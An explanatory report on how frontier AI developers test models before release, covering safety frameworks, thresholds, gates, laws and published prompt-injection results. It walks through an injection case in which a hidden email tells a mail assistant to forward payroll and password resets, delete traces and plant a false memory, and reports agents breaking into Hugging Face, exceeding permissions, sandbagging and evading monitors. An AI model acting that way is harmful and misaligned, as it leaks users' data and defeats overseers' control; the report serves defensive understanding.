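# Internal testing of frontier AI before release: scope, thresholds and gates

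## What is tested before release, and what counts as a threshold or a gate

Pre-release evaluation is the testing that an AI developer does, or commissions from outsiders, before it offers a model to people outside the company. For a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, the testing has to address two different risks. Someone might use the model to do serious damage, such as breaking into a power company's computers, or the model might do harm while working for an honest user, by leaking a private file or obeying a stranger. Developers explain how they handle the gravest of these risks in a safety framework, a published set of rules that defines risk thresholds and the protections each one requires. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each had one by April 2025, according to a list in *Frontier Capability Assessments*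 (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers. Developers usually publish the test results in a system card, a report on testing and protections that accompanies the model.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, then internal deployment, then external deployment. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model for real work. At OpenAI, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Safeguards here are the protections around a model: classifiers that flag dangerous requests, monitoring, confirmation steps and limits on access.

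What OpenAI tests depends on the stage. During research it trains models without live internet access, inside isolated computing environments, and it tests the walls as well as the model by setting teams of its models to try to break out. Before staff may use a model outside that environment, the company checks whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors would catch it if it did not. Staff then work with it on the internet and on company systems. Their use becomes evidence too, since OpenAI examines the alerts from this period before a public release, alongside further safety tests and, for its most capable models, tests by outside parties. All of this is OpenAI's account of its own practice, as EconoTimes relays it. The rough order is common, though: METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that company policies typically call for evaluations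 during training, before deployment and after it. (METR is a research organisation that tests frontier models.)

Developers face a trade-off in deciding when to test. Later training changes what a model can do, so a benchmark run on an early version may reveal little. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends testing a version identical or very close to the one about to ship. But a developer that waits for the final version has already let its staff use the earlier ones. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) raises this problem and asks developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the gap between internal use and release at weeks or months. It notes that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking-related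 abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outside testers tend to get less time. The longest access documented for recent models in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* was METR's four weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025.

Developers may release a model to the public in steps. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that writes guidance for developers, advises them to put a frontier model into limited, experimental settings and study the effects before they consider full deployment. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it after a limited release, but nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

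Some developers also try to forecast how a model will behave after release. In a deployment simulation, they run the new model on past user conversations or tasks and examine its behaviour. This material looks less like a test than purpose-built prompts do, which makes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, less likely. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, testers will overestimate how well it will behave after release.

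### The model and the product around it

A bare model takes in text or images and produces output, mostly text. Nearly everything else a customer uses is software around the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, announces the same two models in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API, which lets other companies' programs call a model. Each of these is a surface, meaning a way for people or programs to use a model.

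Surfaces differ mainly in what they let the model read or act on. In tool use, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the web or run a program, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. A connector lets a model read from or act in an outside account, such as email, files or a calendar. Memory is information that the system stores in one session and uses in later ones. In agent mode, the model takes many steps with tools without a person directing each one. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a product that combines several of these features. Its always-on agents each have their own computer and work across the apps that a user chooses to connect, with a separate check before they act.

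This is why one model can be safe in chat and unsafe with a mailbox attached. In a plain chat window, a user can still coax out something dangerous, but the model receives text only from the developer and the user, and its output goes only to the user's screen. With a mailbox attached, anyone who knows the address can send text to the model, which also has access to private correspondence and may be able to forward it. A good result in the chat window is therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe with a mailbox.

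*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a 2025 paper, makes a similar distinction. It puts dangerous capabilities and refusals under model-level risks, and access controls, logging and monitoring under system-level risks. A malicious email involves both levels, because the model's behavior determines whether it obeys the email, but the resulting damage also depends on what the product's builders have connected to the model.

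### An assistant with a mailbox

Three threats recur in tests of such products. Prompt injection means giving the model instructions meant to override those it should follow. It is direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when an attacker hides them in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Excessive permissions are access or powers beyond what the task needs, whether people granted them or the agent took them. Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data to a person or place not authorized to have it.

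Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", would call most direct prompt injection "jailbreaking" and treat it as a separate problem. His reason is that developers who confuse the two assume the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer and ignore the danger to their users' data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that attackers can easily steal data once an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

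For example, the owner of a small firm might use an AI assistant that can read her email and files, store memories and send messages. Every morning she asks it to summarise her new mail. One morning, a stranger's email contains a paragraph in white text on a white background, with instructions for the assistant to forward any password-reset messages and the payroll file to a certain address, delete the traces, and remember that this address belongs to the firm's accountant.

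The attacker needed only her email address to get this far. A setting that limited the assistant to mail from known contacts would have kept the paragraph from reaching the model. But it would also have made the summary worse, and an attacker who had hijacked a contact's account would have bypassed it.

Next, the attacker needs the model to obey. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's paragraph as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and according to Willison, models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source. Permissions don't help at this step, so the only defences are the model's training and any classifier that screens the email, and both work only some of the time. Testers report how often these defences fail as an attack success rate, which is either the share of attacks that succeed or the share of scenarios in which the attacker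 succeeds within a stated number of tries. The two rates can differ greatly for the same product. If each email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent twenty would have a 64% chance of at least one success. An adaptive attacker, a person or program that adjusts the attacks to the model's behaviour, may do better still.

Even if the model obeys, the attacker still needs it to have access to something worth stealing. The assistant did not need the firm's files to summarise the morning's mail, so its access to the payroll folder was an excessive permission, and removing it would have protected the payroll file. It would not have protected the password-reset messages, which are in the inbox that the assistant has to read. The product could have hidden those messages from the assistant, and a read-only connector would at least have prevented the deletions. The payroll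 file could still have been lost even if the owner had not granted access to it. The assistant might have taken that excessive permission on its own initiative, by using a password it found in an old email to open the file store.

The attacker also needs a way to get the data out. An assistant doesn't need to send anything to produce a morning summary, and if it can't send anything, the forwarding fails. If the owner does want it to send mail, the product can restrict it to approved recipients or ask her to confirm each message. Willison points out that any tool that can request a web address, even just to load an image, can also leak stolen information, because the data can be included in the address. Vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking routes like these.

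If the assistant has memory, the attack can still work long after the assistant has read the email. Once it has stored the false note about the accountant, the owner may ask it a week later to send the accountant the new payroll, and it will send the file to the attacker. A confirmation box might not help much, since it would show her an action she had just requested. The permission to withhold here is writing to memory while reading a stranger's text, because the assistant could not have stored the false note without it.

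Several restrictions would each have blocked part of the harm, most of them whether or not the trick fooled the model. Researchers at Meta turned this into a rule of thumb called the "Agents Rule of Two". As AgentWiki summarises it, an agent should have no more than two of Willison's three properties in one session unless a person supervises it. But an assistant that answers mail from new customers needs all three to do its job. For products like that, the developer has to rely on supervision and on the model's imperfect resistance to such tricks, and somebody has to decide how much resistance is enough.

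### Capability thresholds and pass marks

Developers draw two kinds of line for such decisions. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's rules require stronger safeguards. It concerns what the model could do in the wrong hands; the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A pass mark is a test result that the model or its safeguards must reach before release. For the mail assistant, a pass mark might be that no more than one malicious email in a thousand leads to a message to an outside address. (The figure is invented.)

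Capability thresholds and pass marks call for different tests. To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, testers want to see the most it can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may keep special versions with fewer refusals, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous subject, because ordinary safety training hides abilities that an attacker could recover. A low score is reassuring only if the test drew out the model's full ability, and a developer that ran its weapons tests only on the finished product could mistake a refusal for inability. For a pass mark, testers want the product as customers will get it, with every safeguard switched on, because running email tests only on a model without those safeguards would reveal little about how well customers are protected.

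Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself rule out release. OpenAI launched both of its GPT-6.2 models even though it had rated them "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework, and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place and then judge against a pass mark whether they are good enough. Some frameworks therefore require another assessment of the overall risk once the safeguards are in place.

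Prompt injection is almost entirely a matter of pass marks rather than capability thresholds. An injected instruction can make an assistant send payroll data to a stranger without the assistant showing any dangerous expertise, so a developer could release such an assistant while staying well below every capability threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on prompt injection, another on behaviour in realistic work environments, and a separate chapter on the capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks.

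### Gates and their outcomes

A bad test result has no effect unless someone has to act on it. A gate is a point at which work or release may not continue until a named person or body has reviewed the evidence. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model at the High threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The word "sufficiently" gives the leadership wide discretion, and the leadership also has a commercial interest in releasing the model. That is one reason why the Frontier Model Forum wants some separation between the people who assess a model and the people who build it.

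Gates can also apply well before release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company had its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on hold while it gathered more evidence about its safeguards. The article also describes a much smaller gate. When a monitor raises a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule sets in advance what staff should do when the evidence is unclear. If a release gate has no such default, the staff present have to decide for themselves, possibly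 days before a launch date.

A review at a gate can end in any of these ways:

- Release: the developer offers the model generally, with the safeguards that it has tested.
- Repair and retest: the developer changes the model, its safeguards or the environment in which it runs, and then repeats the tests. OpenAI did this with its training environments in August 2026, when it kept many workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.
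- Restricted access: only selected customers get the model, or customers get it only through a hosted service, or the developer leaves out the risky part. A company could release the mail assistant without the power to send.
- Delay: the plan to release stands, but the date moves until the evidence is better.
- Cancellation: the developer drops that version for good.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a release has been delayed or cancelled. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it fell short at what the company called "staying within scope and authorization", and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier version as scrapped, whereas EconoTimes summarizes OpenAI as saying it held models back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

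## What company frameworks and laws require before release

Developers wrote most of the rules that govern a frontier release. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and lawmakers in California and the European Union then built on those documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, write that a framework usually covers how the company looks for risks, which thresholds and safeguards it uses, when it would pause and who decides. Companies have made quite different promises on these points. OpenAI, for instance, mostly describes model abilities that call for safeguards, while Meta starts from possible disasters and works backwards to the abilities that could cause them.

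### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI works under two overlapping documents. Its Preparedness Framework contains the thresholds it set for itself, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets its duties under Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI sorts dangers in its Preparedness Framework by how well it understands them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists biological and chemical applications, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as "tracked" categories, for which safety protocols already exist. Autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) are "research" categories, for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests.

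Two reports inform OpenAI's decision to release a model. The Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers how OpenAI designed the protections and checked that they work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reads both, estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release if it has concerns, until the model meets safety criteria, according to the Dutch news report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* from Tweakers.

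The governance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It concerns severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. For three of the four risks, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they could do. Tier 1 covers the mildest abilities, and the upper tiers run as follows:

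| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
| CBRN | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production cycle through connected equipment without human help |
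| Loss of control | Matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, with enough stealth that monitors cannot reliably rule out evasion |

OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It has not worked out tiers for manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand. The framework therefore sets no level of manipulative ability that would delay a launch.

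In the CBRN row, OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. If it measured against what rival models already offer, each company's release would make the next company's model look less dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could collectively weaken standards.

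The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then reduce the safeguards on its own model even though the model's measured danger had not changed.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model covered by its governance framework if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, unless added safeguards reduce it enough. It sets in advance some test scores that would indicate a new tier, then makes what it calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out. It also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Recording those conditions seems the most useful requirement for anyone checking the decision later, because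 OpenAI has to say in advance what would prove it wrong.

In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its Preparedness Framework was out of date and said it was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company still used the framework's High and Critical levels when it rated its GPT-6.2 models in November.

### Meta's outcomes and numbers

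Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, first lists catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each outcome, Meta describes "threat scenarios", or ways a model could help cause it. In one, attackers use a model to ransom a company with ordinary defences, spending far less money or time than they would need without AI. In another, a model helps a small group with modest skills succeed at complex laboratory work.

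An outcome must meet four criteria to be listed. Meta must be able to trace a plausible route to it, the harm must be devastating in scale, nobody could cause it in the same way without general-purpose AI, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The third criterion has much the same effect as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because it prevents Meta from discounting a danger on the grounds that other AI models already pose it.

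For loss of control, Meta considers failures of the controls themselves. One outcome it lists is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment. This could happen if new abilities emerged faster than Meta could test for them, or if a model's behaviour in tests consistently failed to predict its behaviour in use. Meta names evaluation awareness as one of the abilities that would make this outcome possible.

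Meta rates each model before adding any safeguards. It rates a model High if deployment could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. It rates a model Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if deployment would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release. At either level, Meta may deploy the model only after validating that its safeguards reduce the risk to that of a Moderate model. Meta must also restrict access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) at both levels, though at Critical only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Meta may continue developing a Critical model only while catastrophic risks stay within "acceptable levels".

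The rating depends partly on the release plan. Testers assume that an attacker can only send requests to a model Meta hosts, but can retrain one whose weights Meta publishes. The same model could therefore rate High as a download and Moderate as a hosted service, so Meta can sometimes lower a rating by choosing a more cautious release.

Some of Meta's thresholds are numerical. If a model scores below 75% on simple hacking puzzles in every category, with ten tries at each puzzle, Meta rates it Moderate or lower for cyberattacks and need not test further. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional High rating, and Meta holds back that deployment until it has run harder tests. A complete break-in to a simulated corporate network without setting off standard alarms is one result that would confirm the High rating.

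Meta also gives an illustrative pass mark for safeguards. On a set of questions that could support biological weapons work, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each attack in a typical collection. A product could therefore pass and still give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under a known attack. Meta may raise the figures for more dangerous models, and it requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. Still, a 40% result alone seems insufficient to bring a model down from High to Moderate.

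Meta's Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under that officer, assign the ratings and also decide whether to release the model. One passage of the framework lets either of them approve a deployment, while another calls for the Chief AI Officer's approval. Research and product teams review the residual risk first, and Meta's board oversees compliance.

After deciding to release a frontier model, Meta publishes a "preparedness report" for each release, with the test results and its reasons for going ahead. Meta can try a model on a limited percentage of users earlier. It promises a preliminary assessment before such a trial if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in the catastrophic-risk areas than models in previous trials or releases.

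### OpenAI's review from training to release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says in its 18 November account that it has since tightened the requirements for its safety reviews between research, internal use and public release.

OpenAI relies on different protections as the model moves through these stages. During training, when the company knows least about how the model will behave, it relies on isolation and monitoring. Staff can later connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. At that point, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November account, OpenAI depends more on alignment (the model's own tendency to act as its developers intend), system-level protections and live monitoring. The company watches especially for models that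 bypass security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

Before staff get the model, OpenAI checks its alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from 3 December 2026, sets out what its standing tests look for:

- agents that ignore an explicit denial, or attack systems outside their task
- models that hide from the user an obstacle that kept them from finishing
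- agents that take destructive actions, expose sensitive data or exceed their permissions
- agents that carry out unauthorised requests from other agents
- breaches of the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour

The post sets no pass mark for any of these tests. OpenAI judges the overall risk from the scores, controlled experiments, adversarial testing, and what it sees during training and internal use. A model could do somewhat worse than its predecessor on data exposure, for example, and still move to the next stage if the rest of the evidence looked good. OpenAI says it uses this wider evidence because fixed tests catch only the failures it already knows about, and because models get better at spotting artificial test environments.

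OpenAI also evaluates "monitorability", or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. This matters for the review because a monitor that worked on an earlier model may miss the same behaviour in a new one.

OpenAI's November account is vague about who must sign off. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but doesn't specify which models the group will review and which can proceed on a lower-level decision. This commitment is weaker than the group's standing role under the Preparedness Framework, though it covers many more decisions.

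IT之家 reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" system can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI built the switch into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not need to rely on each research team to add its own.

### Safety cases and reports on internal use

OpenAI wants a written argument for continuing to train a model, as well as test results. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that safety cases for frontier AI usually rest on one of three claims: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The choice of claim determines which evidence is relevant. For example, evidence that a model rarely misbehaves does not support the claim that it is incapable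 of building a weapon.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had already introduced.

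Under the accompanying guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should penalise models that exploit their test environments and use partly trained models to attack the isolation systems, to find gaps before a later model does. They should also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, and set up alerts that page a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. Developers should track how often models recognise a test and block further work when the rate reaches set levels. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a good safety case for training would not clear the model for use by staff or customers.

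The release rules also only partly cover internal use. OpenAI applies its governance framework to released models, but to internal deployments only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. Meta says it will regularly assess the catastrophic risk from its own use of frontier models and give the authorities a summary "as appropriate". These reports draw mainly on monitoring and on tests tied to threats inside the company. Meta promises faster updates if it sees relevant abilities rising unprecedentedly fast.

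### Prompt injection, permissions and connectors

The mail assistant described earlier could leak a payroll file without its model crossing any capability threshold. The harm is far too small for OpenAI's governance framework to cover, and Meta excludes harms that people could already cause without general-purpose AI or could later remedy.

Meta's framework covers prompt injection under cybersecurity. Meta says it tests how susceptible a model is in common agent uses and adds layers of defence, including LlamaFirewall, a tool that screens inputs and checks the model's reasoning for signs of an attack. But the framework sets no maximum attack success rate and states no consequence for a bad result, whereas the biology questions have at least an illustrative threshold.

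Company frameworks and laws contain little about connectors specifically. Meta prepares a new report on an existing model if added tools or software materially increase its abilities in the catastrophic-risk areas, and it presumes that smaller additions keep the model's existing rating. A tool for running code might meet that threshold, but a mailbox connector probably would not, because it gives the model access to private emails without making it better at hacking or chemistry. Meta also requires a risk review for every new launch across the company, and reviewers would presumably consider then whether an assistant needs access to sensitive files such as payroll records.

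OpenAI's alignment tests come closer, since an agent that took a password from an old email to open a file store would be exceeding its permissions. These tests mainly cover what agents do wrong on their own initiative or at another agent's request. OpenAI's system cards report separately on attacks in which a stranger hides instructions in text the agent reads. Both companies test for the threats most likely to affect an ordinary customer, but their published frameworks don't specify a test result that would block release.

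### What the law adds

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) is one of two laws that refer directly to company frameworks. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

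SB 53 gives legal weight to the wording of a company's framework, which may encourage vague commitments. A promise never to release an assistant above a stated attack success rate is much easier to break than a promise to "consider" a delay "as appropriate". Unless regulators or courts insist on precision, the developer with the more precise framework takes on more legal risk.

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of severe, large-scale harm. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI's governance framework is also the public summary of the framework it prepares for the Code. It describes how OpenAI models the risks before deployment, estimates the severity and probability of harm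 from cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, tests both the model and its safeguards, and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, with a safety margin.

As Stelling and colleagues describe them, neither law requires a regulator's approval before release. SB 53 relies on disclosure by developers, with a fine for those that break their promises. The European route is stricter because the developer's framework must meet outside criteria, but the developer still does the assessment and decides whether to release.

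States can also sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. It linked that commitment to its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

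Apollo's assignment comes closest to checking a safety case. Drawing on the announcements, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

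Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" for assessors in September, and critics say the company has delivered much less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. The objection has force because assessors who see only the records they think to request will struggle to find problems nobody has mentioned to them.

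OpenAI has also proposed shared rules for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a plan for adjustable limits on capability. Companies would show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The plan doesn't specify who would enforce the limits. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports on a separate proposal for international standards, which OpenAI said would not automatically bring licensing or compulsory review before release.

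### How firm the promises are

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the wording of the twelve published frameworks commits companies to. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on every criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

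Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The low scores may partly reflect the youth of the field, since the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A framework that combined their best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. Companies have less excuse there than in estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe, for example, because writing down who may veto a release doesn't require any new science.

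No company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. A full definition would give both the severity of a harm and its acceptable probability. OpenAI's later governance framework defines severity with figures for deaths and losses, but leaves the acceptable probability to judgement. On independence, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

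Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they had to make subjective calls. They did this work in 2025, before OpenAI published its governance framework. A company may also do more or less than its framework promises, so the ranking would be a poor guide to how safe each company is. It is a better guide to how well an outsider could predict a company's decision from its published rules, and most of the twelve companies' rules don't make that decision very predictable.

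Developers have serious arguments for keeping their thresholds loose. Meta argues that evaluation is a young science and that particular abilities change faster than the disasters they might lead to, so it keeps its list of outcomes fixed but lets the tests vary. OpenAI similarly argues that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A fixed numerical threshold can also do harm if its test becomes outdated, because a model could pass easily while posing a danger that the test no longer measures. And if only one company binds itself to strict thresholds, it may lose ground to rivals, which is one of OpenAI's arguments for common standards.

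Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while so much is uncertain. But they object that outsiders can't tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment, since some frameworks have grown weaker between versions without a clear justification. A developer could answer most of this objection and stay free to revise its threshold by publishing the threshold before testing the model and, if it later changed the threshold, publishing the old wording, the new wording and the reason.

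## Which products and modes the published test reports cover

Company frameworks contain few firm limits for prompt injection or connectors, so a customer who wants to know whether anyone has tested a mail assistant has to look in the system card. Developers decide which products the system card covers. VentureBeat compared the prompt injection tests that four developers had published by the end of May 2026 and found no two alike and no industry standard for measuring the problem.

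Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on four surfaces: tool use, coding, the browser, and computer use, in which the model operates a desktop. It used attackers that adapted to the model, and it ran a one-week bounty in which outsiders tried to break the model live. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks delivered through connectors. Google claimed that Gemini 3 resisted prompt injection better than before, but gave no number. Meta tested its screening software, LlamaFirewall, on a public benchmark of 97 tasks, but that test did not cover any product that customers use.

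Anthropic also had the worst-looking result of the four vendors, since professional attackers hijacked its browser agent in nearly a third of attempts when the safeguards were off. VentureBeat counts that figure in Anthropic's favour because the other three had published no comparable figure. A customer who picked the vendor with the fewest bad results would reward the vendors that published least.

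### Coverage by surface

OpenAI's coverage had grown considerably by September and was no longer limited to one surface. For the GPT-6 Astra card, Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tested the model with 1,810 selected attacks across coding, tool use and computer use. Gray Swan also estimated how often at least one of up to 15 attempts would work, an estimate the GPT-5.5 card did not include. At the end of the month, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, its always-on agents.

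The table combines the spring comparison with the Astra card and covers only prompt injection. "Fixed" attacks, unlike adaptive ones, come from a set that testers prepared in advance. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results both with and without safeguards only for coding and the browser.

| Developer and model | Tool use | Connectors | Memory | Browser | Computer use | Coding | Always-on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
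| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Fixed, safeguards on | Earlier test retired | None | Fixed, planted on a message board | Fixed, safeguards on | Fixed, safeguards on | Adaptive, confirmation rules on |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Adaptive | None | None | Adaptive, safeguards off and on | Adaptive | Adaptive, safeguards off and on | None |
| Google, Gemini 3 (spring 2026) | None | None | None | None | None | None | None |
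| Meta, Llama software (spring 2026) | Public benchmark, screening off and on | None | None | None | None | None | None |

"None" means that the developer published no result for that surface in these documents, though it may still have run the test. Google, for example, presumably had results behind its claim of better resistance. OpenAI keeps an internal Safeguards Report and omits from the public summary any details that might help attackers. It also publishes separate cards or addenda for many products. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists them for a live conversation model, an image generator and a cybersecurity model, among others. A reader who opens only the flagship's card could easily mistake a test published elsewhere for a missing one.

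A filled cell can also mislead. Anthropic got its better browser result with safeguards that belong to two of its own products, Claude in Chrome and Cowork, and which a company calling the same model through the API does not get. The owner of the mail assistant would need to know whether her supplier had used one of those products or the API to tell which figure applied to her.

Both companies have since released newer models, so the table shows coverage as of the dates given. Anthropic's November release shows that it can be hard to say which model a report covers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and when it blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers.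 Tests of those older models therefore still matter to customers who bought the new one.

Anthropic also tried Fable's classifiers on its chat site, in Claude Code and in Cowork, and counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. This test checks how much the classifiers inconvenience users in each product. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but fewer blocks alone cannot show that.

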